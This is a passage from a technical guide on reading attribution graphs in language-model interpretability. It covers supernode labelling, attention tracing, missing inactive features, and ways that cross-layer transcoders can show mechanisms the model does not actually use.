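- A feature from layer 7 or later that consistently peaks on words like "is" or "the" gets the name "Say (X)", where X is usually the next content word.
- Features with diffuse activity get a name like "(capital) related".
- Most other features get the name of the content word on which they are most active.

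Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The probes can correct labels that would be wrong if based on a single prompt. For example, one feature peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt and looks like a detector for that word. On the probes it peaks on "is", "the" or "as", whichever comes just before "capital", so the program labels it "Say (capital)".

Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by trying to replace one answer with another. They suppressed the features labelled with one state, its capital and its city, amplified the corresponding features for another state, and checked whether the new capital appeared in the model's continuation. They did the same for book authors, company founders and painters' first names. In all, they ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2 (2B) with a CLT.

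The random control used the same number of features from the same layers, drawn from outside the relevant supernodes. A second control used the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence as the labelled ones. The table shows how often each method produced the new answer at the best strength found.

| Subject | Pairs | Labelled, best of seven combinations | Labelled, all three concepts | Random, best of three sets | Most influential |
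|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 43.1% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 15.6% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 11.1% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The headline figures, in the third column, are biased towards the labelled features, which had seven chances per pair while the random sets had three. The extra chances can't explain most of the difference, because if each random set had an independent chance of success, seven sets would reach about 2% for state capitals and 17% for products. The most influential features seem to have had only one chance per pair, so it is fairer to compare them with the fourth column. The labelled features still do much better there on state capitals, but they lead by only about four percentage points on paintings.

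The controls also show why suppressing the original answer isn't enough. In three of the four subjects, random features suppressed it more than the labelled features did, but didn't steer the model towards the new answer.

The most informative test used the person's Dallas diagram. Birardi and Paulo started from each of the other 49 states and tried to redirect the model to Austin. Features from the program's diagram succeeded for 40 states and features from the person's diagram for 38, but the person's diagram needed only 4 amplified features per attempt, compared with about 97 for the program's. The most influential features never succeeded for more than 6 states. Shuffling the labels in the person's diagram reduced its successes to zero, even though Neuronpedia's scores would have been identical. The shuffled labels also happened to select less influential features, but the poor results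 for the most influential features suggest that this wasn't the main reason for the failure.

This is good evidence that the names pick out features connected with the right state. It doesn't test the arrows between boxes, and it can miss finer labelling errors. If the program wrongly put a "say Austin" feature in the "Texas" box, an intervention on both boxes would still amplify that feature. In one failed attempt to redirect the model to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka. Birardi and Paulo think the "Kansas" features represented Kansas cities in general.

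A reader may also know a feature's correct label without knowing what the feature does to the answer. In the books test at the default strength, amplifying the features for the book and its author worked for 66.7% of pairs. Amplifying the features for the character as well cut this to 5.6%.

The concepts, the cut-offs and the four roles remain matters of judgement. Moving any of the main cut-offs by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features, so the exact values matter little. But all four subjects involve two-step factual recall, and the method's list of function words is English. On a French prompt, the method produced incoherent results until the list included French words.

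### Letting a language model group the features

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describes each feature using five passages and the output tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features and assigns the rest in batches of 50. Finally, it merges or drops groups and moves misplaced features. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

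They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated for circuit-tracer. In the feature test, a language model was given a description of a supernode and had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to that supernode. In the text test, it had to pick the five passages out of ten that activated the supernode's members.

| Grouping | Features grouped per graph | Feature test | Text test |
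|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 27 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 208 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The feature test probably exaggerates GPT-5 mini's advantage. It uses the same kind of descriptions that GPT-5 mini used to form the groups, whereas people can also look at the edges and positions of nodes. The test also takes its wrong options from ungrouped features in the same graph. People leave hundreds of features ungrouped, and some may fit a group as well as its actual members do. GPT-5 mini and people are about equal on the text test, which uses the passages themselves.

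For 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one, the method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country. In two of the other three, GPT-5 mini missed a relevant feature, and in the last, the pruned graph didn't contain one. But GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and the model's three most likely answers, so it could produce the label "Texas" from "Dallas" and "Austin" alone. It is instructed to take names only from the feature descriptions. Interventions also confirmed that the groups mattered, since suppressing them made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely.

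Those instructions also tell GPT-5 mini to drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted answer. This keeps the diagrams tidy, but it could remove steps in the computation that look unconnected because they are unexpected. The first stage forbids groups for grammatical patterns, even though one of the 15 test prompts is "The keys on the cabinet", where the model has to choose a plural verb.

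A more basic problem is that a diagram whose groups score well can still fail to show how the model gets its answer, because a high score means only that the members of a group resemble each other. Patel and colleagues ran about 200 addition prompts, for which earlier work had described the model's parallel pathways. Only 12 of the 1,885 resulting supernodes had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most named digits or symbols in the prompt, and others had labels such as "year digits". Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test.

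This may be good enough for finding graphs worth a closer look. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had a language model choose ten, and found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active although the prompt never mentions water, and Gemma's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River".

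### Checking someone else's diagram

A reader can start by opening every member of the supernodes that the claim depends on, to check whether the name fits each one and whether they all push the next box in the same direction. The reader can then look at the most influential nodes that the author left out. If these respond only to the type of prompt, the omission is probably harmless, but if they form another route to the answer, the diagram is incomplete.

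The next step is to compare each feature's activation on the prompt with its activation on the example passages. If a feature reaches 60 on its strongest passages but only 5 on the prompt, the relevant passages are those where it activates near 5. Ameisen and colleagues note that weak activations often have mixed meanings, so a label based on the strongest passages may be wrong for this prompt. A few new prompts can also help check the label. For example, a "Texas" feature should be active on a sentence about Houston and inactive on one about Atlanta.

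The last step is for a second person to group the same graph, starting from a fresh copy because a shared link includes the first person's groups and labels. Neither study measured how far two people would agree. A simple measure is the fraction of feature pairs that both people put in the same box, out of all the pairs that at least one of them did. If one person puts four features in one box and the other splits them into two boxes of two, they agree on two pairs out of six. Such a difference in detail may not matter. But if "Texas" is a separate step in one diagram and part of a general "places" box in the other, the claim that the model went through Texas depends on who drew the boxes.

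## What the graph leaves out at any threshold

Some parts of a model's computation never enter the graph, so loosening the thresholds can't add them. The graph shows what attention heads copied but not why they attended where they did. It also leaves out every inactive feature and covers only one prompt. None of these omissions produces an error node or lowers the replacement score, so even a graph with high scores can lack the step the reader wanted to understand.

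### Why a head attended where it did

An attention head's weights come from scores. For each pair of positions, the head computes a score $s_{qk}$ and then converts the scores into weights $\alpha_{qk}$:

$$s_{qk} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad \alpha_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{qj}}}$$

Here $x_q$ is the vector at the position that receives information (the query), $x_k$ is the vector at the position the information may come from (the key), and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix the head learned in training. The sum runs over all the positions the head could attend to.

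The local replacement model copies the attention weights $\alpha_{qk}$ from the original run and treats them as constants. Edges therefore include what a head moved from one position to another, but not how the features at the two positions produced the weight. Because the copied weights match the original run exactly, they leave no discrepancy for an error node to represent. *DifFRACT* adds a correction term for attention, but it covers only rounding differences.

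Attribution graphs don't explain why a model attends to one token rather than another, and Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this omission made their graphs "essentially useless". One was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier name to "say Sally" features and to the output. These edges show that the model copied the name, which is easy to guess from the prompt, but nothing in the graph shows why it attended to that name. Earlier research on small models explained such copying by induction heads, which attend to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token. Here the current token is "Aunt", and "Sally" followed its previous occurrence.

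The mechanism is harder to guess for a multiple-choice question. Asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Haiku answers B. The graph shows information from option B being copied to the answer, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. A model that always preferred the middle option could produce a graph with much the same shape.

One sign of this omission is a main path that copies from an earlier token when the prompt contained other candidates the model could have copied. Another sign is a word that ought to matter but has almost no influence. In the "National Digital Analytics Group" graph, "National" barely affects the output, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns.

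### Tracing attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover attention scores. The vector at each position is approximately a sum of feature vectors $v_i$ multiplied by their activations $a_i$, so the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, a_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms for constants and errors}$$

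Feature $i$ is active at the query position and feature $j$ at the key position. A large positive term means the pair raised the head's score for the key position.

A high score alone doesn't explain why a head attends to a position, because attention depends on how that score compares with the scores at other positions. Suppose a head scores option B at 5 and options A and C at 2 each, and attends to nothing else. B gets 91% of the weight. If another pair of features added 8 to all three scores, it would be the largest term on the list, but the weights would not change. The reader has to compare terms across positions, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the terms that kept a head from attending elsewhere.

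Readers also need to know which heads carried an edge. In a transcoder graph, an edge between distant layers sums over every possible chain of heads. With eight heads per layer and the option to skip a layer, there are $9^{10}$ chains across ten layers, or about 3.5 billion. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer and passes through at most one head in sequence. With this method, however, steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, which makes those edges more specific to the prompt.

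On the Aunt Sally prompt, some heads first carried "Aunt" forward to "Sally". Other heads then copied the name by combining two rough cues, a preference for any name and a match between features for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the key side of the relevant heads (about 3–10% of all heads), Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

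On the World War II question, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features on option B, 1945, and responded more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing those features on B and adding them to another option shifted the model's answer. These results explain how the model selected B once it had marked 1945 as correct. It seems to have marked 1945 by combining features for that year with features for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so how the model recognised the date is only partly known.

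The clearest case for tracing attention comes from two yes-or-no questions. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, much of the input to the deciding features came from fairly generic features on "banana", and the differences between them did not explain the opposite answers. But different heads carried the edges. One set attended when the colour fitted the fruit and the other when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". An ordinary graph adds up all the heads, so it would not show which heads carried the edges. If two prompts with opposite answers have graphs with similar inputs, attention is a likely reason for the different answers.

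Labels for heads need the same caution as labels for features. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found no multiple-choice questions among the texts on which the multiple-choice head was most active. The head seems to pick out whatever content the context has marked as relevant, including in dialogues and sentiment labels. The researchers think this is a single broad behaviour but are not fully convinced.

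Attention can also be traced without a replacement model. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) divide each head's $W_{QK}$ into separate directions and list what every earlier component wrote along each one. They then remove the largest contributions until the attention weight falls below a threshold. They recalculate the weight after each removal, which accounts for competition between positions. The method works on Gemma-2 (2B), and one of their examples is a version of the Dallas prompt. However, the nodes are whole heads and MLPs, and only 31% of the signals between them in Gemma had a description that passed a statistical test, compared with 63% in GPT-2.

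*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead, training GPT-2 further to make its attention sparse. In ten graphs, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs then accounted for 90% of the attribution. Attention is therefore much easier to read, but the graphs describe the retrained model, which may not work like the one people use.

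### Features that were switched off

The tools include a feature only if it is active on the prompt. This keeps graphs manageable, but it leaves out any feature that matters because something turned it off.

Ameisen and colleagues take their example from a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people or for questions with known answers suppress "can't answer" features. Suppose a "can't answer" feature needs an input above 2 to activate, and a question about Michael Jordan gives it 6 from features for the form of the question and −5 from features for a known person. The total is 1, so the feature stays off, and neither the 6 nor the −5 appears in the graph. The graph shows a path from Jordan to basketball but not the suppression that kept the model from refusing to answer.

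This matters most for hallucinations. If a model invents a sport for someone it has no information about, the useful explanation is whatever kept the "can't answer" feature inactive. A default graph cannot contain that inactive feature, and it may also lack the feature that suppressed it. If the suppressing feature acts mainly by switching other features off, it has little influence on the output through active features, so pruning may remove it.

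Readers should suspect a missing inactive feature whenever the question is why a model *didn't* do something, such as refuse, express doubt or give the more obvious answer. They can look for it by comparing the prompt with a similar one on which the model did. Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and focused on features that were active in at least one prompt from each pair, which includes features that are inactive for Jordan but active for Batkin. Using several pairs helps because the prompts in a single pair also differ in ways unrelated to familiarity, such as how the surname splits into tokens.

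If a feature is active for Batkin but inactive for Jordan, the Jordan prompt may have suppressed it, or may contain nothing that would activate it. The feature's inputs on the Jordan prompt distinguish the two cases. A suppressed feature has large positive inputs that negative ones cancel, while an irrelevant feature has no large positive inputs. Ameisen and colleagues can add a chosen inactive feature to a graph and read its inputs.

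This works only for someone who already has a suspicion to test. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a broader search that would switch off active features one at a time and list the inactive ones that then turn on, but they did not report trying it. Studying the transcoder's weights across all prompts doesn't easily solve the problem either. Those weights contain many meaningless connections, and the obvious filter, keeping only pairs of features that are often active together, would discard pairs where one feature reliably prevents the other from activating.

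### One prompt is not a procedure

In their joint post, Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but not directly how it computes $x + y$. It can show the steps from Dallas to Austin, but not how the model stores facts about capitals in general.

Attribution graphs for addition may leave out the model's general method. Other researchers have evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them using a form of trigonometry, a pattern visible only across many sums. The graphs instead contain "lookup table" features for particular combinations of digits. Lindsey and colleagues think transcoders may break up the helix, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. If so, collecting more graphs would not fully recover the general method.

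Goodfire's graph for GPT-2 on "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" raises a similar problem. One important feature is active only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11, and it promotes larger numbers. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The graph alone doesn't show what GPT-2 does when the starting year is 1780.

Changing a prompt's wording can change the mechanism the model uses. Franco and colleagues studied sentences that mention two people and require the model to name the one who receives something. GPT-2's circuits depended heavily on the order of the names, while the circuits in Pythia-160M, another small model, varied with minor changes in wording. Across four languages, the models reused many of the same components but often passed different signals between them.

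A claim is probably too broad if the features behind it respond to much narrower text than the claim covers. To support a general claim, a reader can write ten or so prompts that vary the names, values and wording, and count how many of the graphs contain each step. Counting groups of related features works better than counting individual ones, since transcoders often split one concept into many features. Patel and colleagues found an intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 prompts, which is much better evidence of a general pattern than one Dallas graph.

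### Comparing graphs before and after an edit

*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. It uses MEMIT, an existing editing method, to alter one fact in Gemma-2 (2B) by rewriting some of its MLP weights. In the main example, the edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The paper compares graphs made with the same CLT before and after the edit to find features that appeared or disappeared.

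The raw difference between the original and edited models' graphs is nearly useless. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the features in the edited model's graphs counted as new, and 27.2% of those in the original's graphs counted as lost. These shares are hard to reconcile unless the edited graphs are many times larger. Friedman and Song therefore measure how much activations change on prompts about other subjects, which the edit should not affect, and keep only features whose activations change by more than 99% of those changes. This leaves 14.0% of features as new and 3.2% as lost. Without a similar baseline, most of the differences a reader notices when comparing two graphs by eye may be irrelevant.

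In the Eiffel Tower edit, the lost features include ones for the Louvre and the French Revolution, and the new features include ones for Roman antiquity and the papacy. But some highly ranked features also appeared in as many as 12 of 25 unrelated edits, so they probably reflect the editing method rather than the edited fact.

The CLT also fits the edited model less well, because it was trained on the unedited one. On edited facts, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 at the median, but the completeness score fell by only 0.06. The Rome graph has a replacement score of 0.49, so about half of the influence on "Rome" starts at error nodes.

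Friedman and Song tested the features by changing groups of them in the unedited model, across 24 edits. Amplifying the top 5% of the new features raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of the most influential features in the graph. Suppressing the lost features lowered the old answer's score by 42.4, but suppressing the most influential features lowered it by 41.3, and had the larger effect once the baseline filter was on. The lost features are the ones that should explain how the original model produced "Paris", so for someone who wants to understand that model, the ordinary influence ranking is about as good.

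The method does not fully overcome the single-prompt limit. It helps identify which nodes depend on a fact, but each comparison still uses one prompt. Friedman and Song did not evaluate the software's option to combine results from several rephrasings.

### What the public tools support

At the end of 2026, the public tools cover these remedies unevenly. The table is based on the documentation for circuit-tracer 0.5.0 and Neuronpedia's published updates.

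| Remedy | circuit-tracer | Neuronpedia | Other public software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing attention in a graph | Not listed | Qwen3-1.7B only | None for circuit-tracer's graphs |
| Contrasting two prompts | Two graphs, compared by hand | Two graphs, compared by hand | – |
| Adding an inactive feature to a graph | Not listed | Not listed | – |
| Comparing graphs automatically | Not listed | Not listed | Circuit-Diff, for Gemma-2 (2B) |

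The documentation for Hanna and colleagues' library describes attribution only for non-zero features. A user can still use the library to test an inactive feature by suppressing an active one in the original model and checking whether the inactive feature turns on.

Neuronpedia's attention graphs use Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers that He, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the graphs show attention features as triangles, and clicking on a triangle lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, individually and in pairs. This listing is the closest public equivalent to Kamath and colleagues' method, but Lorsa adds a second replacement with its own errors. When Kamath and colleagues tried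 other ways of representing attention layers with features, errors built up until error nodes dominated the graphs. The error nodes in a Lorsa graph are therefore worth checking as carefully as those in any other graph.

For other models, Neuronpedia has separate pages on more than 36,000 attention heads across 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). A search tool can find likely induction heads. But these pages show how a head behaves on sample text and are not connected to the graphs. The open-source release of HeadVis also left out the two options a graph reader would need most, which let users type in a new prompt and rank heads by their attention between two chosen tokens.

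Circuit-Diff includes the Eiffel Tower comparison, which anyone can open without a GPU. Making a new comparison requires a GPU, access to Gemma's weights, and code to connect the editing method, which Friedman and Song did not release. Most users still have to compare graphs by opening them in two browser windows and keeping a list.

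## When the graph predicts the output but shows the wrong mechanism

A graph can also contain steps that the original model never takes, because different sets of features can predict the MLP outputs equally well.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with 262,000 features for one layer of Gemma-3 (4B), changing only how they initialised the weights. After random initialisation, 11% of the features ended up reading a direction similar to that of one of the model's neurons, compared with 92% when the features started out aligned with neurons. Both versions reached the same training loss, so comparing losses could not have shown which was closer to the original model.

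A graph can show the wrong mechanism even when the transcoder has zero reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder with no error on its training text could still have learned a different function from the MLP's, and would then make large errors on other kinds of text. Even a transcoder that matched the MLP on every input could compute the outputs differently, just as two sorting programs can produce the same list by different methods.

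Transcoders have less freedom than this comparison suggests, because they have to match the original model after every layer. Chris Olah of Anthropic notes that two sorting programs with identical memory contents after every step would probably have to be the same program. But toy models show that transcoders can still learn the wrong mechanism.

### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, starts from a one-layer model that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. Two neurons per number do this exactly:

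$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i) = |x_i|$$

For an input of −0.7, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. Olah trained a transcoder on lists in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1, and the transcoder learned the two-neuron solution almost exactly.

Olah then made one particular list, $p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots]$, recur in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an additional "datapoint feature", which recognises $p$ and writes $p$:

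$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^{\top} x - b)$$

Nothing in the original model corresponds to this feature. The model treats each number separately and has no special response to $p$.

The transcoder learned the datapoint feature because training penalizes feature activity. The ordinary solution needs three active features on $p$, one for each 1, while the datapoint solution needs only one. To reduce the penalty this way, the transcoder must also keep the three ordinary features off when $p$ appears, and Olah found that they had rotated away from $p$.

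A simplified version with made-up weights shows what this can do. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and let the ordinary feature for $x_1$ read $x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3$, with matching features for $x_2$ and $x_3$. (The example ignores negative inputs, which would need further adjustments.)

| Input | Original model | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0] | [1, 0, 0] | [1, 0, 0] |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 1] |
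| [1, 1, 0] | [1, 1, 0] | [0.4, 0.4, 0] |

If the training data rarely contain inputs like the last one, the reconstruction error stays close to zero.

Datapoint features of this kind form only when data is repeated and training favours few active features. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the sparsity pressure, and found that their product determined how strongly the features formed. Public transcoders meet both conditions, since they are trained for sparsity on web text, which is full of licences, standard disclaimers and famous quotations. When a graph shows a feature for a whole stock phrase, the original model may well have memorised the phrase, since language models do memorise text, but the graph would look the same if only the transcoder had memorised it.

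### Matching derivatives

Small changes to the input can reveal the difference. If $x_1$ falls from 1 to 0.9 while the rest of $p$ stays the same, the original model's first three outputs become [0.9, 1, 1]. The simplified transcoder gives [0.9, 0.9, 0.9], because its datapoint feature changes all three outputs together.

The Jacobian is the table of all these responses, with one entry for each pair of input and output. At $p$, the entries for the first three numbers are

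$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah suggests adding the sum of the squared differences between the two tables to the training loss. Here six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6 even though the reconstruction error at $p$ is zero. Computing complete Jacobians would be far too expensive for a language model, but averaging over random directions $v$ gives the same quantity, up to a constant factor, at much lower cost:

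$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v \rVert^2$$

In the toy model, this penalty removed the datapoint feature, although some of the ordinary features stayed slightly rotated.

The method has two known problems. A transcoder could imitate the right slopes with features that have large weights but are barely active, which some activity penalties would do little to discourage. Matching the model's Jacobian perfectly may also be the wrong goal. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts, its Jacobian will include faint responses for those other concepts that an interpretable transcoder shouldn't reproduce. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in it.

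Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a score of about 0.3 for a Gemma-3 (4B) transcoder, using the Jacobian similarity measure from *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues. The second problem makes this score hard to interpret, and even a good transcoder might score well below 1. But in late layers, a few dozen of the model's own strongest neurons scored at least as high as the transcoder, without any extra training.

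### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

Olah's transcoder at least makes errors on unusual inputs. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), Georg Lange and colleagues showed that a CLT can be right on every possible input and still leave out a step.

They set the weights of a two-layer model by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. Its four inputs are each +1 or −1, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when its two inputs differ, so the whole expression is true only if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

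$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one, which combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If a and c are +1 and b and d are −1, then $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and $i$ is 1. If c and d are equal, only $e$ is 1, and $i$ is 0. The second layer's neuron takes only the first layer's results as input, so any correct explanation has two steps.

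Lange and colleagues trained PLTs and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer. Both designs reconstructed the outputs perfectly. The PLTs recovered the real circuit. Their second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, and were active only when the expression was true.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had no active features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values.

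An attribution graph made with this CLT would have edges from the inputs to first-layer features and from there straight to the answer. It would not show that the answer depends on $e$ and $g$. If someone stops $e$ from reaching the second layer in the example above, the original model's answer changes from 1 to 0, since $g$ alone isn't enough, but the CLT still writes a 1. No input could have exposed the mistake, because the training data already included every possible input.

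### Why the sparsity penalty rewards skipping

A CLT feature that is already active can write to more layers at very little extra cost. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the vectors that feature $i$ writes, one per layer, into a single long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, not $N$. The tanh function also levels off at 1, so a feature that is already strongly active costs almost nothing more however much it writes.

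The table compares one feature that writes to several layers with separate features for each layer, with $c$, $\lambda$ and all activations set to 1. The third column uses a fix that Lange and colleagues consider promising, which is to sum the lengths of the individual vectors.

| Layers written to | One feature, vectors joined | One feature, lengths added | Separate features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.52 |
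| 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 3.05 |

The fix barely changes the comparison, because tanh has nearly levelled off. A commenter on the original post tried a similar change on CLTs for Qwen-3 and likewise saw little difference in how active features were distributed over the layers. TopK transcoders limit only the number of active features, so they don't penalize additional writing.

Lange and colleagues also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. This would prevent long skips and CLTs would take much less compute to train, but a feature could still merge two steps within its range. They had not tested any of these remedies.

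Skipping can require many extra features, which limits how often it is useful. The toy CLT needed only four features for the true cases, but the same function with ten pairs of inputs has 1,024 true cases, and a lookup table would need a feature for each. Lange and colleagues accept that such shortcuts may be infeasible for more complex computations. The shortcuts are probably most useful where a few inputs make up most of the transcoder's data, as with stock phrases and well-known facts, which are unfortunately also popular subjects for attribution graphs.

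### Evidence from language models

For a real language model, nobody knows the true circuit, so the evidence is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs for GPT-2 under matched conditions. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the PLTs had similar numbers across layers.

They also made graphs for Gemma-2 (2B) on several dozen prompts and added up the positive contributions to the most likely token, layer by layer. With a public CLT, almost all of the total came from features in the first two layers, whereas with PLTs it grew steadily through the model.

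Skipping would produce both results, but so would harmless merging. When one early CLT feature represents a concept that persists through many layers, the early layers have more active features and get more of the credit, even though the graph has left out only repetition. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that CLT features resemble neurons less the more they write to later layers (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). This finding has the same weakness, because a concept that several layers build up together wouldn't match any single neuron either.

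The most detailed case is Gemma-2 (2B) continuing a passage from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". In the PLT graph, two groups of late features lead to the answer. One promotes forms of the word "sell". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit" or "build". Lange and colleagues conclude that Gemma uses its general knowledge of verb lists here and adds a small amount of memorised text.

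In the CLT graph, they found no counterpart to the verb-list features. Its "sell" features connected mainly to features in the first two layers, which respond to particular tokens or are active almost all the time. A reader of this graph would conclude that Gemma simply memorised the licence.

The verb-list features seem to affect Gemma's output. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering them against their usual direction changed "sell" to "selling", and it had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the CLT graph left out something real. It doesn't rule out that Gemma completes the genuine licence mainly from memory, and Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT could be right in this case. In a later comment, Lange mentioned an unexplained finding that CLTs fail on memorised sequences.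 If that is right, a licence may be an unusually bad prompt for a CLT, and the contrast could be smaller on ordinary text.

Other researchers raised several objections when the work first appeared:

- One commenter cared about a wrong mechanism only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy models on numbers other than +1 and −1. Lange liked the test but replied that faithfulness requires more than good predictions. Two models could both multiply perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and no input would separate them.
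- Another pointed out that a single layer can compute the toy function perfectly well, and asked whether it matters if the CLT does so. Lange answered that the original takes two steps, and that a CLT is supposed to teach people how the original solved the task.
- The same commenter thought the licence example might show only that one CLT had missed one feature. Lange replied that CLTs miss middle-layer features systematically, because the training loss rewards it, and that more case studies were in progress.

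Lange's argument about the toy model is more convincing than the objection to it. Readers of a graph usually want to know what would happen if the model lost some piece of information, and the toy CLT predicts this incorrectly even though it has no error on its inputs. The objection to the licence example is stronger. The loss does reward skipping, but one example can't show how often skipping changes the interpretation of a real graph.

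### The case for merging steps

CLTs exist because some merging is desirable. Several layers sometimes act together like one large MLP, each adding to the same concept. Merging them shortened the average path for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" from 3.7 steps to 2.3, and a shorter path is less likely to break at a missing feature.

In the PLT graph for the same prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then keep reinforcing each other through the following layers. The CLT graph contains none of this back-and-forth. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model reinforces these features in the same way, the CLT has the mechanism wrong.

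The shorter graph is enough to support the claim that the model went from Copenhagen to Denmark, and it is much easier to read. But the omission would make it misleading as support for the claim that the model settles on Denmark early and doesn't return to Copenhagen.

Lange and colleagues propose a way to tell repetition from a second step. If a later layer adds to the same direction that an earlier layer wrote, the two are probably building one concept. If the later layer reads one direction and writes a largely unrelated one, it has computed something new, and a CLT feature that covers both layers has skipped a step. The toy model is an example of the second case, because $e$ and $i$ are related only in that one helps to cause the other.

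A graph can show the wrong mechanism even if it doesn't use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Olah's datapoint feature appeared in a transcoder for a single layer, so it could also appear in a per-layer transcoder (PLT).

### Addition and "greater than"

For a few simple tasks, researchers have worked out the mechanism by other methods, and graphs often describe it differently.

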